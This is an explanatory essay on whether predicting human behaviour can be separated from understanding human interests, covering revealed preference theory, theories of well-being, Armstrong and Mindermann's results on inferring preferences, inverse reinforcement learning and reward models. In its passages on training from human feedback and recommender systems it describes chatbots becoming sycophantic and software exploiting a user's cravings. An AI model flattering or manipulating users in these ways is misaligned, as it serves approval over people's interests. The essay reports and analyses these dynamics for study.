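# Is predicting human behaviour separable from understanding human interests?

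## What would it mean to predict people without understanding what they want?

Predicting human behaviour means estimating what people will do in a given situation, such as whether they will buy, click, reply, vote or leave. Shops and advertisers have long done this with sales records and surveys, and software now does it continuously for individual people on a very large scale. Understanding a person's interests means knowing what would make that person's life go better. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether anyone can predict people well without that knowledge, and computer scientists now ask it too.

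Suppose a customer with a loyalty card at a corner shop has bought a packet of cigarettes there on nine evenings out of ten for two years. The shop's software puts the chance of a purchase tonight at 90%, which is a good forecast. But the customer is trying to quit. He told his daughter so on Sunday, and the sales record doesn't show it.

The 90% is a behaviour prediction, which gives the probability of an action in a situation. A policy is a rule that gives the action for every situation, and a perfect predictor of this man would have his whole policy, including what he would do if the price doubled or if his daughter stood next to him at the counter. Steering means changing what he does by choosing what to put in front of him, as when the shop texts him a discount code at eight o'clock. Skill at steering need not match skill at forecasting, because a shop with poor forecasts may find a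 discount that works by luck, while one with excellent forecasts may leave him alone.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, assuming that people choose what they want. When the man at the counter buys cigarettes tonight, he reveals that he prefers them to the money. His stated preference, what he says when someone asks, is to stop. Neither is automatically the true one, since people also tell their doctors that they mean to quit just to end an awkward conversation. His reflective preference is what he would want after informed and unhurried thought. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), set a demanding standard for this that requires full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. Under those conditions, the man would probably want to keep his promise to stop.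 A woman of eighty-eight might think it through and decide to go on smoking, while telling her family that she is giving up. The same entry warns that there is no easy way to work out a person's considered preferences from her actual ones.

A person's interests are what makes their life go better for them, and even a preference formed after careful thought can conflict with those interests. A parent may decide, on reflection, to do something for their children that leaves the parent worse off. How often preferences and interests diverge depends on what one takes interests to be.

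### Accounts of interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The smoker's evening relief counts in favour of the cigarette, his later illness counts against it, and his promise matters only through how he feels about breaking it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience he liked, such as writing a great novel, without his actually doing it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels.

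Desire theories say that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The simplest version counts only present desires, and at nine in the evening the smoker's present desire is for a cigarette. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does no better, as Derek Parfit showed with a case like the smoker's but without the pleasure. He imagined a free, always available drug that creates a very strong desire for another dose every morning and causes severe suffering if the addict goes without. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day, so the sum rises, but it is hard to see any reason to start taking the drug. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

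That repair fails for people who do not know their options. A young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may want to stay only because he cannot picture working outside as a cook or a gardener. According to informed-desire theories, the best life for him is the one he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. But on the encyclopedia's reading, he must actually have the desire, so giving him something he would want if informed, but does not want now, does not benefit him. Objective list theories hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge or friendship, are good even for people who neither enjoy nor desire them. Critics call this elitist, and hybrid theories try to address the complaint by counting the items on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

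*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes part of this dispute measurable by separating decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. It describes a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is indifferent between the toasters again. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. A forecaster with only a record of which toaster he used each morning could get the odds of his next choice exactly right without knowing that one toaster hurts him. Someone who watched his face could learn this from the gasp, which is behaviour but not a choice.

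People with normal memories show a milder form of this. In a Toronto hospital, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied considerably in length, but duration had almost no relation to the later ratings (a correlation of .03). The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted them much better (.67). In another experiment, with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The added minute was uncomfortable, though for many it was milder than what came before, and these patients gave the whole procedure a better rating. In related studies, people generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered more favourably, even when this meant avoidable discomfort. These findings are good evidence that ordinary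 people's choices can conflict with what they felt at the time. They don't settle whether feeling is what matters, and Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant criterion.

Some conclusions about predictive systems depend heavily on which account of interests is right. Suppose a video service shifts a viewer's tastes until they match the videos it offers. On the simplest desire theory she is better off, because more of her current desires come true. A hedonist would ask how she feels, and an objective list theorist would ask what she has stopped doing. The accounts also differ on flattery from a chatbot. A hedonist sees some value in the pleasure of praise, while an objective list theorist whose list includes knowledge counts a false belief about one's own work as a loss. So anyone who claims that a service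 has helped or harmed its users needs to state which account they are using. The choice of account doesn't affect whether a program carries information about a user's mood, goals or health, or whether changing that information changes the program's output.

The accounts also differ in how much they require of a predictor. If health is on the list, a doctor who has never met the smoker already knows something about his interests, but she would be very bad at predicting what he buys.

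### Revealed preference and its critics

Pleasure is hard to measure and especially hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences and to infer those preferences from choices. Paul Samuelson went furthest when he proposed in 1938 "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states.

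Revealed preference theory starts from a record of what a person picks from each set of options. If she picks X from a set that also contains Y, then X is by definition at least as good as Y for her. The central requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that her choices be consistent. If she picks X when Y is available, she must never pick Y and leave X from another set containing both. When someone's choices from every possible set obey the axiom, an economist can rank all the options in a single order and number them, with higher numbers for preferred options. Those numbers are her utility function, which summarises her choices without describing what she feels.

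If the smoker chooses cigarettes over nicotine gum on Monday and gum over cigarettes on Tuesday, with the same two things on offer, the theorist has to say that he is inconsistent or that his preferences have changed. If he buys cigarettes every night, the theorist says he prefers them, and "He keeps choosing what he does not want" becomes a contradiction. On this usage, a complete forecast of someone's choices is complete knowledge of their preferences, because the word "preferences" has nothing else to refer to. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accept this openly, writing in a passage quoted by Hausman (2012) that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are "synonymous". That settles by definition whether one can predict people without knowing what they prefer, but it doesn't settle whether the smoker wants the cigarettes he buys.

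Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, set out his objection in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and summed it up in *Rational Fools* (1977), writing that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there are other ways to learn what people want or what is good for them, such as asking them. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, including but not limited to the chooser's own welfare. For example, a woman who buys cigarettes every evening for her housebound father leaves the same sales record as a woman who smokes them herself.

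Sen called the result "definitional egoism", because an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all count as maximising their own utility if they are consistent. He also thought the theory explained little, since it accounts for behaviour by preferences that it defines by behaviour. But he did not think it empty, because people could fail to be consistent, and economists can derive a surprising amount about demand from assuming that they are. Consistency is difficult to test, though. People like variety, so a single purchase is the wrong unit, and once time has passed it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste, as with the smoker's Monday and Tuesday.

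The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes from Sen's work that it seems impossible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare, because people choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition. No single notion of preference will both predict the smoker's purchase tonight and track what is good for him.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that economists need only to predict choices. A finance ministry that wants to know how many packets will sell after a tax rise needs the pattern in people's choices and can ignore their regrets. Gul and Pesendorfer say that standard economics does not address mental processes, and the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh argue that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its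 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, describes a modern version of the theory whose supporters regard Sen's arguments as harmless, because the theory is compatible with the existence of motives. This is a sound defence of the method, but it gives up the claim that choices show what is good for people. An economist who set motives aside to forecast sales cannot then cite the sales as evidence that the buyers are better off without also assuming that people choose what is good for them, which the forecast did not require.

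### Three senses of "separable"

Even when "want" means more than "choose", the claim that prediction is separable from understanding can be read in three ways, and people often cite evidence for one reading as if it supported another.

Prediction and understanding are separable in information if behaviour does not fix interests. The test is to hold constant a person's entire policy, meaning what he would do in every situation, and ask whether more than one account of his wants fits it. A matching record of past behaviour proves little, because the quitter and a contented smoker may have identical sales records up to tonight but would soon act differently if offered a free course of nicotine patches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the harder case in which the observer has the whole policy. They split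 a person into a reward function, which represents what he wants by giving a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, the process, including its errors and biases, that turns those wants into behaviour. They prove that even the whole policy is compatible with any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner, so the reward function is not identifiable from the policy alone.

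Predicting behaviour and understanding interests are separable in representation if a system can forecast well without internally representing people's interests. A system represents a person's interests if it carries information about them in a form it uses. To test a given system, researchers try to read that information out, then alter it and see whether the forecasts change. For example, the shop's software might contain an internal quantity that rises when a customer is trying to quit. If resetting that quantity does not change any forecast, the software was not using it.

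The remaining sense is separability in use, meaning that a system can encode a person's interests without serving them. The test is to find a situation where the user's interests conflict with what the system was built to maximise, and see which it pursues. The shop's software, for example, might detect the customer's attempt to quit and time the discount code for the third evening, when the craving is bad. This version would model the customer better than the original did but serve him worse. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly describe manipulation as pushing a person towards situations where his policy does very badly by his own reward function.

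An answer in one sense does not settle the others. For example, people's behaviour might not determine what they want, even though a good predictor still encodes a decent guess at it, because guessing someone's aims can be an easy way to predict what they will do.

### The systems in question

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show. A typical one estimates how likely a user is to click on each candidate, how long she will watch and whether she will comment, then combines these estimates into a score and shows her the highest-scoring items. Her response becomes data for the next round. These measures of use are called engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find Samuelson's assumption throughout this design, because platforms look at what users do to learn what they want. They compare the platform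 to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Even a well-meaning host makes this mistake, so the problem does not depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues model the guest as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking, and count the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones. In doing so they choose one account of interests among several, and a hedonist might choose differently.

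A language model learns from text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Training then adjusts its internal parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of writing produces a system that can continue a letter, an argument or a set of survey answers in the manner of the people who write such things. Writing is behaviour, so the model is predicting behaviour. But its data are far richer than a till receipt, because people write down what they want, what they regret and what they wish they had done. Sen accused revealed preference theory of throwing away this sort of evidence.

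A reward model turns human judgements into a score. Developers show a person two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and collect many such comparisons. They then train a model to give each answer a score r, commonly so that the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that A wins about 88% of the time. The score is close to a utility function in Samuelson's sense, with some allowance for noise. The comparisons alone do not show whether a rater picked an answer because it was more accurate or because it was more pleasant to read, and the rater is often a paid contractor who will never be affected by the advice.

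In training from human feedback, a chatbot built from a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The training thus uses a prediction of approval to produce approval. Where approval and the user's interests diverge, it favours approval. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users when the facts don't support it or it doesn't serve their interests.

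## Does a perfect prediction of behaviour settle what a person wants?

Suppose the corner shop replaces its software with a forecaster that is never wrong about the smoker. It can predict how he would act in any situation, including what he would do with a free box of nicotine patches and what he would say if his doctor asked about cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann start from an observer in this position. Watching the man for another year would teach the observer nothing, but it would still have to work out which wants produce his behaviour.

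Their theorem that the policy places no constraint on what he wants has a one-line proof. They also argue that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help. Their case for this second claim mixes proof with argument and is easier to attack.

### Three explanations of one smoker

In their set-up, the reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and the planner p maps each such R to a policy. A fully rational planner returns the policy that earns the most total reward. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

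The smoker's policy includes buying cigarettes when he is alone and leaving without them when his daughter is with him. At least three pairs of wants and ways of acting on them fit this behaviour. He may be a contented smoker, who likes cigarettes, dislikes upsetting his daughter and does whatever he likes best. He may be a compulsive smoker, who wants to stop and manages it in company but gives in to the craving when alone. Or he may be a contrary smoker, whose wants are the reverse of the contented smoker's and who always does what he wants least. In the table, leaving without cigarettes is always worth 0.

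| Explanation | Worth of buying when alone | Worth of buying with his daughter there | How he chooses | Prediction | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | +1 | −1 | Takes the higher number | Buys alone, leaves with her | Let him be |
| Compulsive | −1 | −1 | Takes the higher number in company, buys whenever alone | Buys alone, leaves with her | Ask the shop to refuse him |
| Contrary | −1 | +1 | Takes the lower number | Buys alone, leaves with her | Stop him when alone, urge him to buy when she is there |

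Observing a smoker in more situations doesn't settle what he wants. If he throws away his nicotine patches, he could be a contented smoker who had no use for them, a compulsive smoker who found them too weak, or a contrary smoker who acts against his own desires and was longing to put one on.

Theorem 1 generalises this. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. So the observer can rule out planners that never yield the smoker's behaviour but cannot rule out any reward function.

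Requiring planners to respond to what the person wants would rule out the planner in the proof, which ignores wants, but it would not avoid the theorem. A planner that returns the optimal policy for every reward function except R, for which it returns π, responds to wants in almost every case and still pairs R with the smoker's behaviour. The contrary smoker's planner also responds to changes in his wants, but in the wrong direction. To escape the theorem, the observer has to decide in advance which planners are believable, and the policy contains no information about that. The probability of seeing π given R is a sum over planners, each weighted by how likely that planner is, and it is undefined without those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

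### The cost of guessing wrong

An observer who can't tell what the smoker wants might still look for a safe course of action, one that serves the smoker tolerably well either way. A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, shows a limit on how safe any course can be. They studied agents that learn from a reward signal that may be false, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it a perfect score for standing there. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a distorted signal of what they want.

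The regret of a course of action is the total reward that the best possible course would have earned, minus what this one earns. The theorem is that for any course the observer picks, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π′, R) ≥ ½ · max over π″ and R of Reg(π″, R)

Here π′ is the observer's chosen course and π″ ranges over all courses. For the proof, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. By Theorem 1, the observer can exclude neither R nor −R. If the observer's course yields a total of G under R, its regret is M − G. Under −R, the best total is −m and the course yields −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

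Suppose an app decides on each of ten evenings whether the shop may serve the smoker. He wants either to smoke on all ten or to smoke on none, and he scores +1 for each evening that goes as he wants and −1 for each that doesn't. If he is contented with smoking and the app blocks all ten, he scores −10 instead of +10, a regret of 20. If the app blocks every other evening, he scores 0 whichever he wants, a regret of 10. No schedule guarantees a regret below 10. That limit is for the worst case, though. The app's expected loss depends on how likely each explanation is, and the app has to get those odds from something other than his behaviour.

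Economists have tested models of both contented and compulsive smokers against real data. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, smokers foresee that they will become addicted and judge the pleasure worth it. The main evidence for this model was that people smoke less when they expect higher prices later. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), ran a cleaner test using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet brought into force. Consumption fell after the announcement, so smokers do look ahead. But Gruber and Köszegi then built a model in which smokers look ahead and also keep overruling their own plans to quit, and its predictions were so similar that their data could not distinguish the two models. Under the rational model, a tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others, whereas under the second it should also cover the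 harm they do to themselves, which makes the best tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

Gruber and Köszegi lean towards the second model because smokers say they want to quit but fail to, and look for devices to control themselves. A complete policy would include this behaviour too, and might well rule out this particular rational model. But it would not rule out another model in which smokers are rational and enjoy making resolutions.

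### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, is not enough to rule out explanations like the contrary smoker, which most people would dismiss as contrived, though it does settle many other inferences that data alone leave open. Armstrong and Mindermann test it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. They find three pairs that fit any policy, need programs only slightly longer than the policy's own, and are useless as accounts of what anyone wants.

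The pair (p_π, 0) gives every action a reward of 0, and its planner returns π whatever the reward. The smoker wants nothing and goes through his routine. The pair (p_g, R_π) gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and its greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This smoker wants only to do exactly what he does. The pair (−p_g, −R_π) reverses both the planner and the reward, so the smoker wants to do anything except what he does, and he always fails.

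Each of the three useless pairs is at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy π by running p on R, which takes one brief instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Anyone who has that program can write each of the three useless pairs by adding a few lines. The proof holds for any programming language in which these instructions are short.

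The same method produces a more dangerous alternative. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So if (p, R) is the true account of the smoker, (−p, −R) fits his behaviour equally well and is only a couple of minus signs longer. It keeps all the detail of the true account, including his habits and weaknesses, but reverses everything he wants, so an assistant that adopted it would always work against him.

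A small difference in length can still matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits cut it about a millionfold. If the true pair were the shortest, an observer who counted every bit could prefer it to the three useless pairs. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair, or at least any pair that people would find reasonable, to be considerably longer than the shortest pair. They call that claim a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

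One argument is that human errors are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to state how strongly this affects them and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about the rational choice in some gambles and may change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of the smoker therefore contains information about whoever wrote it as well as about him. A third argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple rule for working out people's wants from their behaviour.

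These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. A man's behaviour is complicated too, and if real wants and real weaknesses produce it, simulating them might be the shortest way to generate it. Similarly, one could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the starting conditions and having laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that a reasonable pair gives a measure of how far the person falls short of their own wants in every situation, and the policy does not. Unless some short rule computes that measure from behaviour, the pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a rule, which is evidence for the conjecture but well short of proof. Even if the conjecture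 is false, the sign-flipped pair still differs in length from the reasonable one by only a few bits.

Those few bits depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every rival takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, where flipping a sign or picking the largest number takes little code. A referee who reviewed an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS pointed out that the constant could be large, which would make "among the simplest" a weak statement, and asked for an upper limit on it. The referee thought the central claim probably held, and later found the defence of its main assumption convincing. But choosing a language that makes the right answer short means putting in a theory of what people are like beforehand. "He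 wants to quit but he's hooked" is short in English because English speakers already share such a theory.

Changing the measure of simplicity helps little. Counting running time as well as length penalises the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but a few more lines of code remove these repeated runs if the planner can inspect the reward function's program. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the interpretation in which the smoker wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the one in which he wants only to do what he does.

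### Which ambiguities more data can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, knew before 2017 that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. But they had mostly assumed a planner, usually a rational one, which leaves less ambiguity. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function qualifies if the person could never gain by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it. A reward function that is 0 everywhere always qualifies, because someone who is indifferent to everything cannot gain by choosing differently.

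Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity about an agent's rewards that matters from the ambiguity that doesn't. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what a rational agent would do in any situation. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, but it is as harmless as the choice between pounds and pence. Data also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. The remaining ambiguity comes from too few tests. For example, if a man has only ever chosen between cigarettes and gum, no one can tell how he ranks either against patches. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely design the agent's surroundings can remove all of this remaining ambiguity with a small number of experiments, provided the agent behaves optimally in each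 one.

A later classification, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, covers more kinds of data and also planners that make random mistakes. It describes what would remain ambiguous even with infinite data. For someone who errs at random, but less often when the stakes are higher, two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping, which turns R into R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ the next one, Φ any function that gives each state a number, and γ the rate at which the person discounts the future. For example, paying the smoker £5 for walking into the shop and taking it back with interest when he leaves gives him no reason to act differently. The other ambiguity arises because his behaviour depends only on the average value of an action's possible outcomes. If a cigarette is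 equally likely to bring a pleasant smoke or a coughing fit, his purchases are consistent with his valuing the smoke at 2 and the coughing fit at 0, or the reverse.

Neither matters if the aim is to choose well for him in the same surroundings. But if a new brand makes everyone cough, the two assignments give opposite advice. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of outcomes change like this, the learned rewards can be wrong by any amount. Combining data from several environments can reduce the error. They also found that a rater who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If the rater errs less often when one option is much better, the error rate shows how much better it is, while perfect rankings give only the order. This works only if the learner models the errors correctly, and they list that assumption as a limitation of all their results, since people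 are rarely optimal or randomly mistaken in exactly the way the model requires.

Economists use dynamic discrete choice methods to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this field and inverse reinforcement learning share the same identification problem and the same assumption that choosers are rational. They contrast these methods with models that only summarise behaviour. Such models can make some forecasts perfectly well without assuming preferences or rationality, but they can't show whether a new policy would leave people better off. One study Rawat and Rust describe estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their purchases and concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens. That conclusion depends on the assumption that drivers' purchases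 serve what they want.

When the planner is unknown, more data of the same kind stops helping. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person behaves in every environment, so further experiments would add nothing. The same problem affects the comparisons used to train reward models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for raters who don't weigh the two answers carefully and who have default leanings, perhaps towards the longer one. If raters pick answer A over answer B 88% of the time, that ordinarily means A is better by 2 points. But the result would also be 88% if B were better by 1 point and raters had a default leaning worth 3 points towards A. The paper proves that any reward scores can be made to fit any such data by assuming the right default leanings, so a larger reward model or more comparisons cannot by themselves recover what the raters would have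 judged on careful thought.

### Speech, brains and shared assumptions

Asking the smoker whether he wants to stop would tell a perfect forecaster nothing new, because his answer is behaviour that the forecaster can already predict. Suppose he tells his doctor that he wants to quit. If he is the compulsive smoker, he is being honest. If he is the contented one, he is ending an awkward conversation, and if he is the contrary one, he is saying what he least wants to say. Believing him means assuming that his planner turns his wants into accurate reports when someone asks. This assumption is often sensible, but we can't infer it from his policy.

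*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's messages, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that relies only on the archive gives the same answers in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most 1, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More messages from the same source don't change this. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, or interventions, can distinguish the worlds. The perfect forecaster would learn nothing new from interventions, since it already knows how the smoker would respond to each one. It also has the smoker's statements, and the only thing it lacks is a reason to think them reliable.

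A person's brain is a better source of new evidence about what they want, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. If Alice ran on a program that anyone could read, we could tell which explanation is right by checking whether the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half.

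The result is limited to what behaviour reveals, and leaves open what all the facts about a person would reveal. A scan of the smoker's brain might well show nothing resembling a process that finds the best action and then does the opposite, which would be strong evidence against the contrary explanation. But Alice's code helps only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" tracks her chance of winning, and brains have no labels. The web essay *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of the full policy from white-box knowledge of the internal parts, and both from structured white-box knowledge, which also covers which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. If the scan shows a craving in one circuit and a plan to quit in another, and the craving wins at nine in the evening, someone still has to decide which circuit holds what he wants and which gets in the way.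 The brain may also have no clean division between wants and planning, in which case the split is partly a way of describing him.

Yet people regularly infer what others want, and they often agree. The man's daughter has far less data than the forecaster and no brain scanner, but she is fairly sure that he wants to stop. Since the theorem applies to her too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour "normative assumptions". Agreement alone doesn't show that the assumptions are true, since people could share a mistake. But the daughter has some reason to trust hers, because she and her father are both human and she knows from experience what it is like to want to do something and fail to do it.

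Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person wants. Researchers who model particular biases add assumptions one at a time, and others hope that human values have a predictable rational structure that would make them easier to infer. Almost everyone would grant that people do not systematically act against everything they want, and that is enough to rule out the contrary smoker. Choosing between the contented and the compulsive smoker requires a more contested assumption, such as that what he told his daughter on Sunday counts for more than what he does at the counter.

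## Do better models of human error close the gap?

An observer who wants to work out the smoker's wants from his behaviour has to assume something about how he goes wrong. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality. On this assumption, people tend to choose what is best by their own lights but slip at random, and they slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

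P(a) = e^(β·V(a)) / Σ e^(β·V(b))

V(a) is what action a is worth to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows his chance of making a mistake approaches zero. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same rule, with two options and β = 1.

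Suppose that leaving without cigarettes is worth 0 to the smoker, β is 1, and he buys on nine evenings out of ten. The formula then gives buying a value of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. But perhaps buying is worth −1 to him, and a craving that strikes only at the counter adds 3.2 to its pull. His chance of buying is again 90%, so both accounts give the same forecast for tonight, although only the first implies that he wants the cigarettes. Two years of receipts would narrow the first estimate to between about 2.0 and 2.4, even if the true value were −1.

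Random slips can explain why he leaves without cigarettes one evening in ten, but they can't explain why he buys them on the other nine if buying is the mistake. A noisily rational person picks the better of two options more often than the worse one, so a man who valued buying at −1 would leave without cigarettes on 73% of evenings. Assuming noisy rationality therefore means treating any mistake he makes most of the time as something he wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. They warn that a model with "good predictive performance might nonetheless fail to identify what this person values".

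### Temptation and mistaken beliefs

Evans and colleagues add false beliefs and temptation to the random slips. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A person with k = 1 values $110 tomorrow at $55 now, so he prefers $100 today. But he values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so he plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes his mind on day 30.

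The test cases take place on a small map of restaurants. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. To interpret such walks, a program considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness in their choices. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route and gives more weight to those more likely to take it. The program therefore estimates a person's wants and weaknesses together.

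In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. A program that modelled temptation put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. It had to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of her later choices were also vaguer. In this case, a better model of human error improved both the predictions of her behaviour and the inference about what she wanted.

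The evidence that the reading was right is weak, though. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the program is built on the same assumptions they make, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their program treats the undiscounted value of each restaurant as the walker's real preference. This favours what Alice wants when she sets out over what she wants at the shop door, much as Kleinberg and colleagues favour the forward-looking self.

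A detour can also have explanations other than temptation. In another experiment, a noodle shop on Beth's way was closed, and people saw her route without knowing whether she had accurate information. They explained it by a false belief or a simple preference more often than by temptation. Someone who thinks the noodle shop is open can take the same route as someone who is avoiding doughnuts, but they would want different help.

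### Learning the errors from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues credit Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) with the general warning that a wrong model of human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

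Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that even unlimited data would not let a flexible program work out people's errors without a model of mistakes. An extra want or an extra bias can explain any behaviour. If a forecaster misses the smoker's habit of buying more on Fridays, its designers can add a taste for Friday cigarettes or a Friday lapse of willpower. Either would improve the forecast equally well, so accuracy gives them no reason to choose the correct one. This matters most when a system is supposed to do better than the person it learned from, because it has to leave out the parts of his behaviour that are mistakes.

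Shah and colleagues tested how much could be learned with a few added assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Their simulated people had weaknesses including temptation, overconfidence and short-sightedness. Every version of the method assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version was also given the person's rewards in some of the tasks. It used those to train the planner, then held the planner fixed and adjusted the rewards in the remaining tasks until the planner reproduced the behaviour. Another version was given no rewards and instead assumed that people are close to optimal, which rules out anyone like the contrary smoker.

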